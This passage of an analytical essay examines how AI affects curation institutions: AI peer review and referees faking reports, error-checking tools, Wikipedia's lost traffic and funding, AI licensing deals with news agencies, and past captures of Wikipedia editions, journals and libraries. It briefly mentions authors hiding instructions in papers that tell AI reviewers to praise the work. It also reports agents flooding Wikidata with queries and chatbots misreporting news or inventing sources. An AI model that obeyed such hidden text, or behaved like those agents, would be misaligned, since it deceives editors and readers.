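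The overlap between pairs of AI reviewers was 21%, compared with 3% for pairs of people, so a second AI review adds less than a second human one. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, argues that showing an AI review to every referee can also reduce how much each extra human review adds, because referees may repeat its mistakes and omissions. The editor may learn more if only one referee sees it. Journals could test this by randomly choosing which referees see the AI review and comparing how often referees disagree.

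### When a fake report is good enough

An overloaded referee may not read the paper. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models referees who can decline an invitation, read the paper properly, or submit an AI report without reading it.

Suppose accepting an invitation costs a referee 2 points in deadlines and paperwork, and a convincing report earns 5 points of credit with the editor. Reading the paper costs between 0 and 5 points, depending on how conscientious the referee is. An AI report takes no effort but earns only part of the credit, and that part grows as AI improves. With 100 referees whose reading costs are spread evenly, the model gives these results:

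| Share of the credit an AI report earns | Referees who accept | Referees who read the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 60 |
| 40% | 100 | 60 |
| 80% | 100 | 20 |

At 40%, faking a report becomes no worse for a referee than declining, so the 40 referees who would have declined now accept. Two-fifths of the reports are then worthless, even though the editor appears to have solved the recruitment problem. As AI gets better, more conscientious referees also stop reading the papers.

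Hakobyan concludes that journals past this threshold should try to detect AI reports and also accept more papers. Detection makes the remaining reports more informative, which gives authors a reason to polish their manuscripts more, and a higher acceptance rate compensates them for the extra effort. This advice depends on the assumption that a reform must not leave authors worse off, and an editor who doesn't share it has less reason to accept more papers.

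The model also assumes that an AI report contains no useful information, which is hard to reconcile with the ratings from the 45 scientists. If AI reports are informative, the editor loses less when a referee submits one. But the editor could have generated the same report for about a dollar, and may mistake it for an independent human opinion. *Fighting Fire with Fire* argues that journals should run AI reviews themselves, under their own rules, rather than leave referees to use AI in secret.

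A sudden rise in the share of referees accepting invitations would suggest that a field had passed the threshold. The industry figures that Achim cites show that share falling up to 2024.

### Copilot's reviewer on GitHub

Programmers on GitHub propose changes to a project as "pull requests", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. In February 2025 GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, an AI tool that comments on pull requests but leaves the decision to the maintainers.

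*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using Copilot's code reviewer with 1,902 who did not. After adopting it, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests than expected from the comparison group's trend, with 14% more review comments on each. Submissions from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while submissions from bots kept growing. Pull requests that Copilot had reviewed merged slightly faster than unreviewed ones if a person wrote them, but more slowly if a bot did. Most of the bots were simple programs that make routine updates, so these results provide little evidence about code written by language models.

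Xu and colleagues conclude that the AI reviewer adds to maintainers' burden, which may be too strong. Maintainers chose when to adopt it, and some may have done so because their projects were getting busier. Human pull requests rose by 8%, but each contained about 14% less new code, so maintainers may have had less human code to read in total. Still, faster reviews may well attract more submissions, and a journal that promised a decision within a week could expect a similar increase.

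### Tools that look for errors

A tool that points editors to likely errors is more likely to save them work. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) presents CLAIRE, which searches Wikipedia for passages that contradict each other and shows them to readers through a browser extension. If two articles give different dates for the same battle, at least one is wrong, and an editor can check the sources for both. But CLAIRE can't find a mistake that is repeated consistently across Wikipedia.

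*SemanticCite* (2025) describes another tool, which checks citations by comparing each claim with the full text of the cited paper. The paper cites research that found that, on average, 25% of citations in prestigious science journals did not match the claims they were meant to support, so the problem is not new or limited to Wikipedia.

Language models can be surprisingly bad at the easier task of recognising a fake reference. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with online search switched on. The models were right 38% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model reached 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 88% of the valid references. An average that far below chance is odd and may partly reflect the test's design. In any case, it is better to check references in a database such as PubMed. Models seem more useful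 for comparing claims with sources, where Walden and colleagues' model did about as well as a second person.

The work a checker saves depends on how common errors are. Suppose it catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. If 250 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, an editor reads 275 flagged claims and finds 200 real problems. If only 20 are unsupported, the editor reads 114 and finds 16. Checkers like this are therefore most useful on material already under suspicion, such as Wikipedia's queue of pages tagged as AI-written.

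### Whether people keep checking

All of these arrangements depend on people continuing to pay attention when the machine is usually right. In the ICML survey, 84% of the referees who used AI said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully. The true figure is probably lower, because the survey excluded people caught breaking the rules and referees with the conference's top award were overrepresented among respondents. One respondent admitted that AI had sometimes changed their final judgement, which the policy was supposed to prevent. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) finds that AI-assisted reports contain more summary and less assessment of originality, which is one of the judgements conference organisers most want people to make.

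As AI improves, checking its work gets duller. Someone who reviews 100 AI-translated passages a week will encounter about five mistakes if the error rate is 5%, but about one every ten weeks if it is 0.1%. Few people would stay alert for that long. This may not matter much for ordinary mistakes, because a reviewer who catches four-fifths of the errors at the 5% rate still lets through ten times as many as someone who checks nothing at the 0.1% rate.

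Deliberate manipulation is more worrying, because a low average error rate offers little protection against it. Some authors hide text in their papers that instructs an AI reviewer to praise the work, and a referee who only skims the AI's report may not notice that anything is wrong.

Institutions could measure attention directly by slipping known errors into the queue and recording how many their reviewers catch. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. A journal could plant a flaw in a test manuscript. Wikipedia would have to use unpublished drafts, since errors in live articles would mislead readers.

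## Who pays for curation when AI systems answer the readers?

Many curation institutions rely partly on their readers to support their checking, whether by seeing advertisements, subscribing, donating or volunteering. An AI system that draws on an institution's work can answer those readers' questions without sending them to the institution.

Suppose a website spends $100 to check a fact. Ten thousand readers visit and bring in 2 cents each, or $200, so the check pays for itself. If an AI system answers 95% of those readers instead, the remaining 500 bring in $10. The site can no longer afford the check, although the fact is as useful to all 10,000 people as before.

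If AI companies paid one cent for each of the 9,500 answers they gave, the site's income would rise to $105 and it could afford the check again. But each company would rather free ride and let its competitors pay, because any model can repeat the fact once the site has published it.

The example fits advertising-funded websites fairly well. Public libraries get their money from taxes, and journals get most of theirs from subscriptions and authors' fees, so neither loses money directly when someone asks a chatbot instead. A wire service loses money later if the newspapers that buy its reports lose readers and cancel. Wikipedia relies on donors for money and volunteers to check its articles, and it finds both among its readers.

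### Wikipedia's lost readers

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* explains that a surge of visitors from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to be bots designed to look human, and that the fall appeared only after the Foundation improved its bot detection. Pew puts bot views at more than 88 billion in 2025, while human views averaged about 185 billion a year over the past decade.

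The Foundation blames AI search and social platforms for the fall. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, tried to isolate the effect of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its links. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 but only started doing so in the European Union in early 2025. The study compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions. From the months before May 2024 to the months after, average search visits per article fell by 15.7% in English and 10.8% in German. AI Overviews can't explain the German fall, some of which may be seasonal. But English visits ended up about 5.5% lower than if they had fallen at the German rate. A similar comparison with French gives 4.8%. They estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

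The effect on Americans was probably larger, since they account for only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic. The data also stop in December 2024, before AI Overviews were as widespread as they are now. According to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026), Google disputes the study's measure of referrals and has long argued that the summaries send people to useful pages. That may be true of some sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study in which commenting on Reddit increased after AI Overviews arrived.

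At about the same time, around May 2024, Google switched Wikipedia to a new crawler, after which people arriving from Google had to wait for an extra redirect (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025, *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue*). If the delay was similar in every language, comparing languages cancels out its effect, but the delay may have contributed a little to the overall fall.

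Jimmy Wales calls the decline significant but not catastrophic. That seems fair for a loss of 8%, far below the 95% in the example. But the decline may well continue. Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25* cites an outside analysis in which average monthly visits fell by more than a billion between 2022 and 2025, and the Wikimedia Foundation's plan for 2026–27 treats the fall in visitors from Google as structural.

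### Wikipedia's income has held up

The Foundation's revenue reached a record in the year to June 2025, even as its readership fell. Beutler Ink's *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might* puts the increase at $20 million. Sales to companies account for only about $5 million of that. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German Wikimedia organisation, reports that it passed on €10.7 million to the Foundation in 2025, up from €9.7 million.

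That record year ended only a few months into the period in which the Foundation measured the 8% fall, so the following year is a better test. Revenue fell slightly that year, to $207.5 million, while expenses rose to $208.5 million. The $1 million deficit is small, but the Foundation no longer has a surplus to absorb a large fall in donations.

Donors may be giving out of gratitude for years of use, in which case donations would fall well after readership does. Someone who knows Wikipedia only through a chatbot never sees the fundraising banner or the edit button, and missing the edit button is probably the bigger problem. The Foundation's revenue is roughly a tenth of a cent per human page view, far less than the 2 cents in the example, and Wikipedia can manage on so little only because volunteers check it for free. Scientific American points out that fewer visitors mean fewer new editors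 and slower corrections. The Foundation could make up for lost donations by selling services, but it can't easily use that money to replace lost volunteers.

Bots also add to the Wikimedia Foundation's costs. AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026) reports that Wales wants AI companies to "pay their fair share" because their millions of requests cost money. In May 2026 Wikidata had a major outage, which the Foundation later blamed on rogue OpenAI agents sending it thousands of queries.

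### What AI companies pay for

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its text, so the Wikimedia Foundation can't charge for the articles themselves. Its commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, charges for fast, reliable access in a convenient format. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that the Foundation also slows down some companies' scrapers, which gives them a reason to become customers.

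Wikimedia Enterprise had revenue of $8.3 million in the year to June 2025, up from $3.4 million. After expenses of $4.4 million, it had almost $4 million left, enough to finish repaying the Foundation's investment in the service. It ended the year with 13 commercial customers, including organisations on trial and contracts for support in kind. It has since announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity have signed up, according to Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI*. But Enterprise supplied only 4% of the Foundation's revenue in the year to June 2025. The money helps pay for servers and staff, and none of it pays editors to check articles.

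Wire services own their reports and can refuse to sell them. Steve Hasker, the chief executive of Thomson Reuters, said the company's AI licences cover only text from the Reuters archive, not live news, pictures, video or audio. According to Tobitt's *Thomson Reuters boss says AI licensing deals only involve archive text*, he has sought the highest price he could get and kept the contracts short. Holding back live news makes sense for an agency, because newspapers have less reason to pay for a report that a chatbot gives away minutes later.

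It is unclear how strictly Reuters keeps to this. In October 2024 it agreed to let Meta's chatbot use its content to answer questions about current events, which sounds like more than an archive. When Press Gazette asked for clarification, Reuters declined to comment on its agreements. Excluding live news from a contract also may not stop an AI company from using it. Hasker says that one company's chatbot twice showed him what was effectively a whole Reuters article on recent fighting, just after the company's head had denied using the live feed.

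AP has agreements with OpenAI and Google, and AFP has one with Mistral, according to Press Gazette's list of deals. Columbia Journalism Review reports that AP is also joining a marketplace where Microsoft will buy publishers' content. The agencies have not published their prices, but some figures for other publishers are known:

| Agreement or offer | Reported value |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's offers to news organisations in 2024 | $1–5 million a year each |
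| News Corp with OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |
| News Corp with Meta | Up to $50 million a year |
| Perplexity's pool for all participating publishers | $42.5 million |

News Corp's deals are large enough to pay for a lot of reporting, but a typical offer from OpenAI would not be. Even $5 million a year would cover less than 2% of AFP's operating expenses, and it is much less than AFP is trying to save.

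### Bargaining together and going to court

A single publisher can't raise the price of its work much by withholding it if the same facts appear elsewhere. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), a study of Canadian journalism, found that AI systems with web search covered the content of 64% of paywalled articles, compared with 70% of free ones. The systems usually found a free version of the story, though some cited paywalled pages directly.

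This is the main argument for collective licensing, in which one body negotiates for many publishers. In 2026 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reported that the RSL Collective planned to offer AI companies all its members' content for a single price. The collective had about 1,500 members, including AP and the Guardian, but its licence was not yet active.

Almost all of Denmark's news industry bargains through one organisation, DPCMO, which has interim agreements with search engines including Google and Bing. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, says that OpenAI does not deny training on Danish news but will not pay for it. In February 2026, DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. Bargaining together prevented OpenAI from paying one large publisher and ignoring the rest, but it has not produced a deal. OpenAI can probably do without Danish news more easily than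 English-language news, so Denmark is a hard test of collective bargaining.

Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued OpenAI in March 2026, having already sued Perplexity. Their complaint resembles the free-rider example. They accuse OpenAI of copying their work to train its models and answer questions, and of taking their traffic with the resulting summaries. They also say ChatGPT attributes invented material to them. The case still appears to be pending.

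Even a court victory might not solve the problem, because copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it. When CNN sued Perplexity, the company replied, "You can't copyright facts." If Britannica spends a week establishing the date of a battle, a competitor may state that date in its own words. A court could help Britannica by making OpenAI pay for copying articles, but OpenAI could still use the facts Britannica had checked for free by rewording them.

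### Whether AI answers give credit

AI answers could also benefit curators by naming them as sources. Bridgman and Owen first asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. Of the answers that showed some knowledge of the story, 92% credited no source. This is partly excusable, because a model answering without search often can't identify which of many reports a fact came from, and a guess might be worse than naming no source.

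The results with web search are more informative because the system can then access the source. Across 140 articles, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Gemini named one in 2% of its answers and ChatGPT in 54%. When the prompt asked for sources, the rate ranged from 74% for Grok to 97% for Claude, so companies could fix most of the missing attribution by making their systems name sources by default.

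Bridgman and Owen judged that 54% of the ChatGPT answers and 81% of the Gemini answers covered enough of the original to reduce the need to visit it. They relied partly on a language model for these judgments and did not observe any readers. But in the Reuters Institute's survey research, only a third of people said they consistently clicked on the sources of AI search answers, and a link that few people follow brings in little money. Naming the source would at least let readers know whom they were trusting, and might persuade some to subscribe or donate.

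### Whether AI answers distort the news

An institution doesn't benefit from being credited in an AI answer that misreports its work. In mid-2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists in 18 countries assess more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user.

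ChatGPT cited an up-to-date article but misread it, naming Francis as the current pope after his death. Copilot correctly cited a 2023 report that NATO had 30 members, but the alliance had since grown to 32, and Copilot should have looked for a newer source. ChatGPT also linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on the European Union's "Enlargement Goals for 2040".

The 45% counts poor sourcing and missing context as well as factual errors. The assessors worked for news organisations with an interest in the result. It would also help to know how many short answers written by journalists would fail the same test. The models are now more than a year old. Still, the examples can be checked, and readers who see a broadcaster's name beside a false statement may well blame the broadcaster.

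### Would curators become dependent on AI companies?

Hasker worries that when a licence expires, the AI company may no longer need the agency, because it has already absorbed the archive and controls what its users see. A publisher that has hired reporters with the licence money would then have to accept worse terms or lay off those reporters. Hasker prefers short contracts, which let Reuters ask for more if its work becomes more valuable but also expose it to this risk sooner.

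An AI company could also influence a curator without asking for anything, because editors might hesitate to investigate a company that pays their salaries or to publish an audit of its errors. Perplexity pays publishers from a pool according to how often people or its software use their content, which favours popular subjects over the obscure ones where AI systems most need help.

The argument for taking AI companies' money is that curators have always depended on someone. Newspapers depend on advertisers, and Reuters depends on one large financial data customer. Public funding risks political control. Several competing AI companies may be safer funders than any of these, because a curator who offends one can still sell to the others. Techdirt argues that the companies should pay out of self-interest, since their models get worse if Wikipedia does. The companies share that interest, but each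 would still gain by letting the others pay.

To limit the danger, the Wikimedia Foundation caps Enterprise's income at 30% of the Foundation's total revenue, so that most of its money continues to come from small donations. At the Foundation's current size, the cap would allow about $62 million a year, more than seven times what Enterprise earned in 2024–25. The cap limits Enterprise's total income but not the amount from any one customer. If Enterprise reached the cap and one company supplied half its income, that company would provide 15% of the Foundation's revenue. Customers may also remain anonymous, so the public can't always tell who is paying.

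A limit on each customer's share and a public list of customers would fix both problems at little cost. Wire services could publish the same information without revealing their prices. Researchers could then compare how agencies with and without a contract cover a particular AI company, to see whether the money affects the reporting.

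## How curation institutions are captured, and how they recover

The danger that AI companies will influence the curators they pay is still mostly hypothetical. But ideologues, businesses and governments have already tried to control curation institutions, and some succeeded for years.

### When capture pays

Capture is worth attempting if

q × G > C

where G is the value of the influence gained, q is the chance of going unnoticed for long enough to enjoy it, and C is the cost.

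Suppose a supplement company would pay 1 cent for each person who reads a flattering claim about its product. An obscure Wikipedia article has 2,000 readers a year, so the claim is worth $20. A freelancer charges $50 to write it in a convincing encyclopedic style, and there is a 30% chance that no editor notices. The expected return is $6, which is less than the freelancer's fee, so the company would lose money. If chatbots repeat the claim to another 20,000 people, the expected return rises to $66 and the scheme becomes profitable. It is also profitable without the chatbots if a model can write the claim for $1.

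Sage Ross told a September 2026 panel that promoters once had to work at imitating Wikipedia's neutral tone, but AI now does it for them on a much larger scale. Chatbots also pick up new edits quickly, so even obscure articles have become targets, according to Wiki Education. Its summary of the panel gives no figures for how often this happens.

People who control the checkers can also raise q, which makes taking over an institution far more valuable than getting one claim past it. Governments often act openly, so for them q is better understood as the chance that nobody reverses what they do.

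### Insiders: Croatian Wikipedia

From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia and used it to promote far-right views. One article concerned Jasenovac, a concentration camp where Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime murdered Serbs, Jews and Roma during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020, the article described the camp as a "collection and labor camp" and gave deniers' estimates of the death toll the same weight as historians'.

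Kharazian, Starbird and Hill interviewed 15 people, including five Croatian and four Serbian Wikipedia editors, to find out how this happened (*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, 2024). Croatian Wikipedia's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and new administrators took over. For a time, one of them was practically the only active "bureaucrat", the rank that can appoint and remove administrators. Another made allies "checkusers", who can see technical data that can reveal when one person runs several accounts. A volunteer who works across Wikipedia's language editions said that one of these allies later fabricated such data to clear the administrator of abuse.

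The group settled decisions in private chats, blocked critics and rigged elections with fake accounts. The Wikimedia Foundation concluded in a 2021 assessment, quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, that the group's members appeared to be real-life friends, ideological sympathisers and political allies.

Editors began complaining about the takeover in about 2007, and the first news stories appeared in 2010, according to *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article for Wikipedia's own newsletter. Critics appealed to the wider Wikimedia community several times, with little result. Volunteers banned the ringleader from all Wikimedia projects in November 2020. The Record credits the Foundation with the ban, but Smallbones credits volunteers, who had spent ten years trying with little help from the Foundation.

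In the Foundation's assessment, an anonymous outside expert partly blamed the 2003 decision to create separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions alongside the original Serbo-Croatian one. Speakers of these languages can understand each other, and the split let editors sort themselves by political outlook. The expert suggested that the editions consider reuniting, but they remain separate.

Kharazian and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because Serbian Wikipedia had about as many readers and nobody took it over. One of its founders had offered administrator rights to anyone who kept editing for a month, and bureaucrat rights after two. This produced a politically mixed leadership that no clique could easily control. Serbian editors also required voters to have had an account for at least three months and wrote rules for removing administrators. Croatian Wikipedia's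 page on administrators still had no removal procedure in June 2021.

This account is plausible, but it relies on a few people's memories and a comparison of two main cases. Serbian Wikipedia also had more active editors, which may have protected it, although the Croatian group widened that gap by driving editors away. Serbian articles have also had a nationalist slant at times. Biased articles are fairly common on Wikipedia, but on the Croatian edition one group also decided who could correct them.

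Recovery was slow. By July 2022 the new administrators had adopted basic rules for their own conduct, and an editor was able to write about Croatia's minority languages, which had been impossible before. In October 2022 the administrators were still discussing a policy on when to block people. The expert had warned that the old group might return under new accounts.

### Paid editing of Wikipedia

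Some businesses pay people to write flattering Wikipedia articles about them. Since 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use have required paid editors to disclose who is paying them. Honest publicists can comply and suggest changes for volunteers to review, but the rule does little to stop people who are willing to lie.

In 2015 Wikipedia volunteers uncovered a network they named Orangemoody after the first account they identified. Its members looked for businesses and artists whose draft articles reviewers had rejected, and offered to get them published for a fee. They sometimes posed as administrators, and later demanded more money to protect the articles from deletion. Volunteers connected the accounts through their editing patterns and the private data that checkusers can see. In August they blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles. The edits they examined covered only about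 four months, but the network had probably been running for longer.

Deleting the articles was probably the more effective penalty, since a blocked editor can open another account but the client loses the article it paid for. The extortion also gave clients a reason to complain, which clients who get a good article at a fair price don't have, so the best-run networks may be the least likely to be discovered. The disclosure rule still applies in 2026, but volunteers can no longer rely on clumsy promotional writing to identify paid editors.

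### Paper mills and their editors

A paper mill can charge more if it can guarantee publication, which is much easier with help from an editor. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, looked for such editors at PLOS ONE, a large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. They flagged 45 of its 18,329 editors, mostly because the papers these editors accepted were retracted or drew critical comments online more often than chance would explain.

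Those 45 editors handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of its retracted ones. By these figures, the journal later retracted about 6% of the papers they accepted, compared with less than 0.2% of other editors' papers. The contrast is partly circular, because editors could be flagged for having many retractions. Some of the 45 may also just have been careless or unlucky. But one group, with members in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to each other between 2020 and 2023. PLOS ONE has retracted more than half of the papers this group accepted, in nearly identical notices citing concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

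Hindawi, a publisher of open-access journals that Wiley bought in 2021, had the same problem on a larger scale. It relied on guest editors to run special issues, and paper mills exploited this arrangement. In September 2022, after its investigators found rings of editors and referees manipulating peer review, Hindawi announced 511 retractions. The total had passed 11,000 by 2024. Web of Science, an index that many universities use to decide which papers count, dropped 19 Hindawi journals in 2023. Wiley suspended special issues for several months, closed some journals and retired the Hindawi name. Richardson and colleagues examined ten Hindawi journals and flagged 53 editors for unusual numbers of retractions, including six at more than one journal.

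If one route is closed, paper mills may just use another. Richardson and colleagues tracked ARDA, a business that listed journals where it could guarantee publication. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. One of them, a journal on HIV/AIDS care, published an article about roasting hazelnuts. Scopus, another index, later dropped 13 of the 39 Scopus-indexed journals that ARDA was offering in 2020, compared with about one in 200 of all active journals in Scopus. ARDA removed some of the dropped journals from its website and replaced them with others.

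Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles every 1.5 years, while retractions double every 3.3 years. At those rates, suspected articles would increase 16-fold over six years and retractions only about 3.5-fold. One of the researchers compared fighting this fraud to emptying an overflowing bathtub with a spoon, according to Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud* (2025). Some of the growth in suspected articles may reflect better detection, but journals had retracted only about a third of the 2,213 papers in the study that shared images with other papers.

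The study's data end in early 2024, and AI has since made papers much easier to write. A mill's customers can now generate manuscripts themselves, so they have less reason to buy them. They have more reason to pay for guaranteed acceptance, which makes cooperative editors more valuable to the mills.

### The Library of Congress and federal grants

Governments can often influence an institution legally, by choosing its leaders or setting its budget. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, more than a year before her ten-year term was due to end. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Hayden had pursued diversity policies and put inappropriate books in the library for children. The second reason makes little sense, because the Library of Congress is a research library and doesn't lend books to children. Hayden's deputy, Robert Newlen,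 was still acting Librarian in summer 2026.

Two days after dismissing Hayden, the administration tried to remove Shira Perlmutter, head of the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library and helps build its collections. Perlmutter sued, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump remove her for now, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now* (2026). The administration has since asked an appeals court to let it dismiss her while the case continues, arguing that a ruling protecting a Federal Reserve governor doesn't entitle Perlmutter to stay, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

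Congress may settle the matter differently. In June 2026 the House passed a bill that would end the Library's supervision of the Copyright Office and let the president appoint the office's head with the Senate's approval. Supporters describe the bill as a technical reorganisation, but a critic writing for Techdirt expects it to make an influential office much more political.

The administration also targeted library funding. In March 2025 Trump ordered the Institute of Museum and Library Services, the main federal source of library grants, to cut everything the law didn't require. The order described the agencies it covered as unnecessary. Keith Sonderling, the institute's new acting director, promised to "restore focus on patriotism". The institute put most of its staff on leave and cancelled many grants. A group of states sued and won in November, and the institute restored the grants in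 December. After the November 2026 elections, American Libraries' *What the Election Results Mean for Libraries* (2026) identified opportunities for libraries in the new Congress, provided their advocates keep speaking up.

A budget cut leads to capture if librarians start choosing books to please whoever controls the grants. The cut alone isn't capture, because an elected government can cut a budget for ordinary reasons. Sonderling's remark suggests that the administration wanted some influence over content, but it isn't evidence that any library complied. Public libraries get only about 1% of their money from the federal government, which limits its leverage over them.

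The Library of Congress made one visible change before Hayden's dismissal. After Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" in January 2025, the Library changed its subject heading, which many other libraries copy, because it follows the federal list of place names.

### AP and the White House

AP kept using the name "Gulf of Mexico", partly because it has readers around the world, while acknowledging the new name, "Gulf of America". In February 2025 the White House began excluding AP's reporters from the Oval Office and Air Force One, and Trump said this would continue until AP adopted the new name.

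AP sued. Judge Trevor McFadden declined to order the ban lifted immediately but said that it "seems pretty clearly viewpoint discrimination", according to Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Associated Press v. Budowich*. On 8 April he ordered the White House to restore AP's access. The White House then removed the wire services' reserved place in the press pool, the small group of journalists who follow the president into confined spaces for the rest of the press. Wire services had to take turns with other outlets. McFadden declined to intervene again, though he suggested that a continuing pattern of excluding AP could raise legal concerns, according to Straight Arrow News' *Judge won’t enforce Oval Office access for the AP*.

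In June an appeals court voted two to one to suspend most of McFadden's order. The majority reasoned that the president may choose which journalists to engage with and that access rules depend on the location (JURIST, *US federal court upholds White House restrictions on Associated Press*, 2025). The court left AP's access to the East Room in place because that room was usually open to more reporters (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Lets White House Exclude Associated Press*). The full court later declined to reconsider the decision.

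The White House tied AP's access to its choice of words. AP kept its wording, so this attempt at capture failed, though AP was left with worse access. Axios' *Appeals court allows White House AP ban to continue* (2025) reports Leavitt's argument that AP was never guaranteed special access. That is a fair point, since most news organisations never get into the Oval Office, but it does not address the condition placed on AP's wording.

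The dispute spread to other outlets in September 2026, when the White House banned CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the building, citing national security. A federal judge rejected that reason and restored their access within about a week (Boggs and Thomas, 2026, *Judge orders Trump White House to restore CNN, MS Now, Politico access*). The judge found that the White House had probably denied them due process (Law360, *White House Must Restore Press Passes To CNN, Others*). In October a judge ruled that, at least until a full trial, Trump may not ban news organisations from covering him at the White House because he dislikes their coverage (Folkenflik, 2026, *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House — for now*). These outlets had lost access to the whole building, while AP's case concerned smaller spaces within it, so their success may not help AP much.

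### The inquiries into Wikipedia

US officials have also pressured the Wikimedia Foundation. The Wikipedian describes a 2025 letter in which Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney in Washington, demanded documents and accused Wikipedia of bias and manipulation by foreign actors. Martin also hinted at a review of the Foundation's tax status. The House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry that August. In October, Senator Ted Cruz made further demands on behalf of the Senate Commerce Committee, citing left-wing bias and antisemitism. Neither committee appears to have published findings.

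The complaints aren't purely partisan. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Democrat, led 23 members of Congress from both parties in writing to the Foundation about antisemitic content. Officials also have good reason to worry about organised manipulation after what happened in Croatia. But some members of Congress asked for information that could identify editors, and a leaked fundraising appeal suggested that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to unmask them. Volunteers who fear exposure may avoid controversial articles, which would influence Wikipedia even if its rules stayed the same.

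### State-run news agencies

A government doesn't need to capture a news agency it already owns. The Russian government appoints the head of TASS, and in 2023 it chose Andrei Kondrashov, who was the spokesman for Vladimir Putin's 2018 election campaign.

Outsiders can't repair such an agency, but they can stop using it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Alliance of News Agencies suspended TASS, and Reuters removed TASS reports from the marketplace where it sells other organisations' material. Those decisions reduced TASS's reach abroad but did nothing for readers in Russia. Cutting ties is also harder for newspapers that are short of money. China's state agency, Xinhua, for example, often supplies foreign newspapers cheaply or for free.

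### Who controls each institution

| Institution | Who appoints and dismisses its leaders or editors | Who pays | Are its decisions public? | Can users copy the collection and leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Volunteers | Mostly small donors | Mostly | Yes |
| Croatian Wikipedia, 2011–2020 | The ruling group | Mostly small donors | Edits were, but many discussions were not | Yes, but readers were unlikely to follow |
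| PLOS ONE | The publisher | Mostly authors, through fees | It names the editor of each published paper, but rejections are private | Yes, but not the journal's reputation |
| Library of Congress | The president, with Senate approval for appointments | Congress | Its policies are, but most individual choices are not | Only partly |
| AP | A board elected by its member news organisations | Mostly customers | Its rules are, but editors' discussions are not | No, but they can switch agencies |
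| TASS | The Russian government | The state and customers | No | No, but they can switch agencies |

Croatian Wikipedia had the same software, licence and source of funds as English Wikipedia, which looks strongest on paper. The two differed mainly in who could appoint and remove administrators, so that column seems to matter most, although six institutions are too few to prove it.

### How the safeguards performed

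Anyone could read Croatian Wikipedia's edit histories throughout the takeover, and critics used them to document it. But it took 13 years from the first complaints to get the ringleader banned, because the people with the power to act didn't use it. Public records worked better at PLOS ONE, where outside researchers could find suspicious editors because the journal names its editors. Other journals could do the same at almost no cost. Like certificate logs, these records expose misconduct but don't stop it, and they offer little protection against a government that acts openly.

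Appeals worked best when someone independent decided them. Croatian editors who complained locally were asking the ruling group to judge itself, and the Foundation's expert called the failure of the wider appeals process a "significant weakness". US courts restored library grants and press passes, and have so far kept Perlmutter in her job. But courts don't always side with the institution, as AP found, and they can be slow; libraries waited about eight months for their cancelled grants.

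The right to copy Wikipedia didn't help Croatian readers much. The Serbo-Croatian edition already existed, and one editor said that people tired of nationalist disputes went there. But the same editor called it "invisible" to most Croatian internet users, because search engines favour the national editions. Copying is a stronger threat when the volunteers leave too. In 2002, many of Spanish Wikipedia's contributors left to start their own encyclopedia after Larry Sanger suggested that Wikipedia might one day carry advertisements, and Wikipedia still carries none. Chatbots could make leaving more effective, since a developer can switch millions of users to a better copy at once, but they would make it less effective if the developer kept using the captured version.

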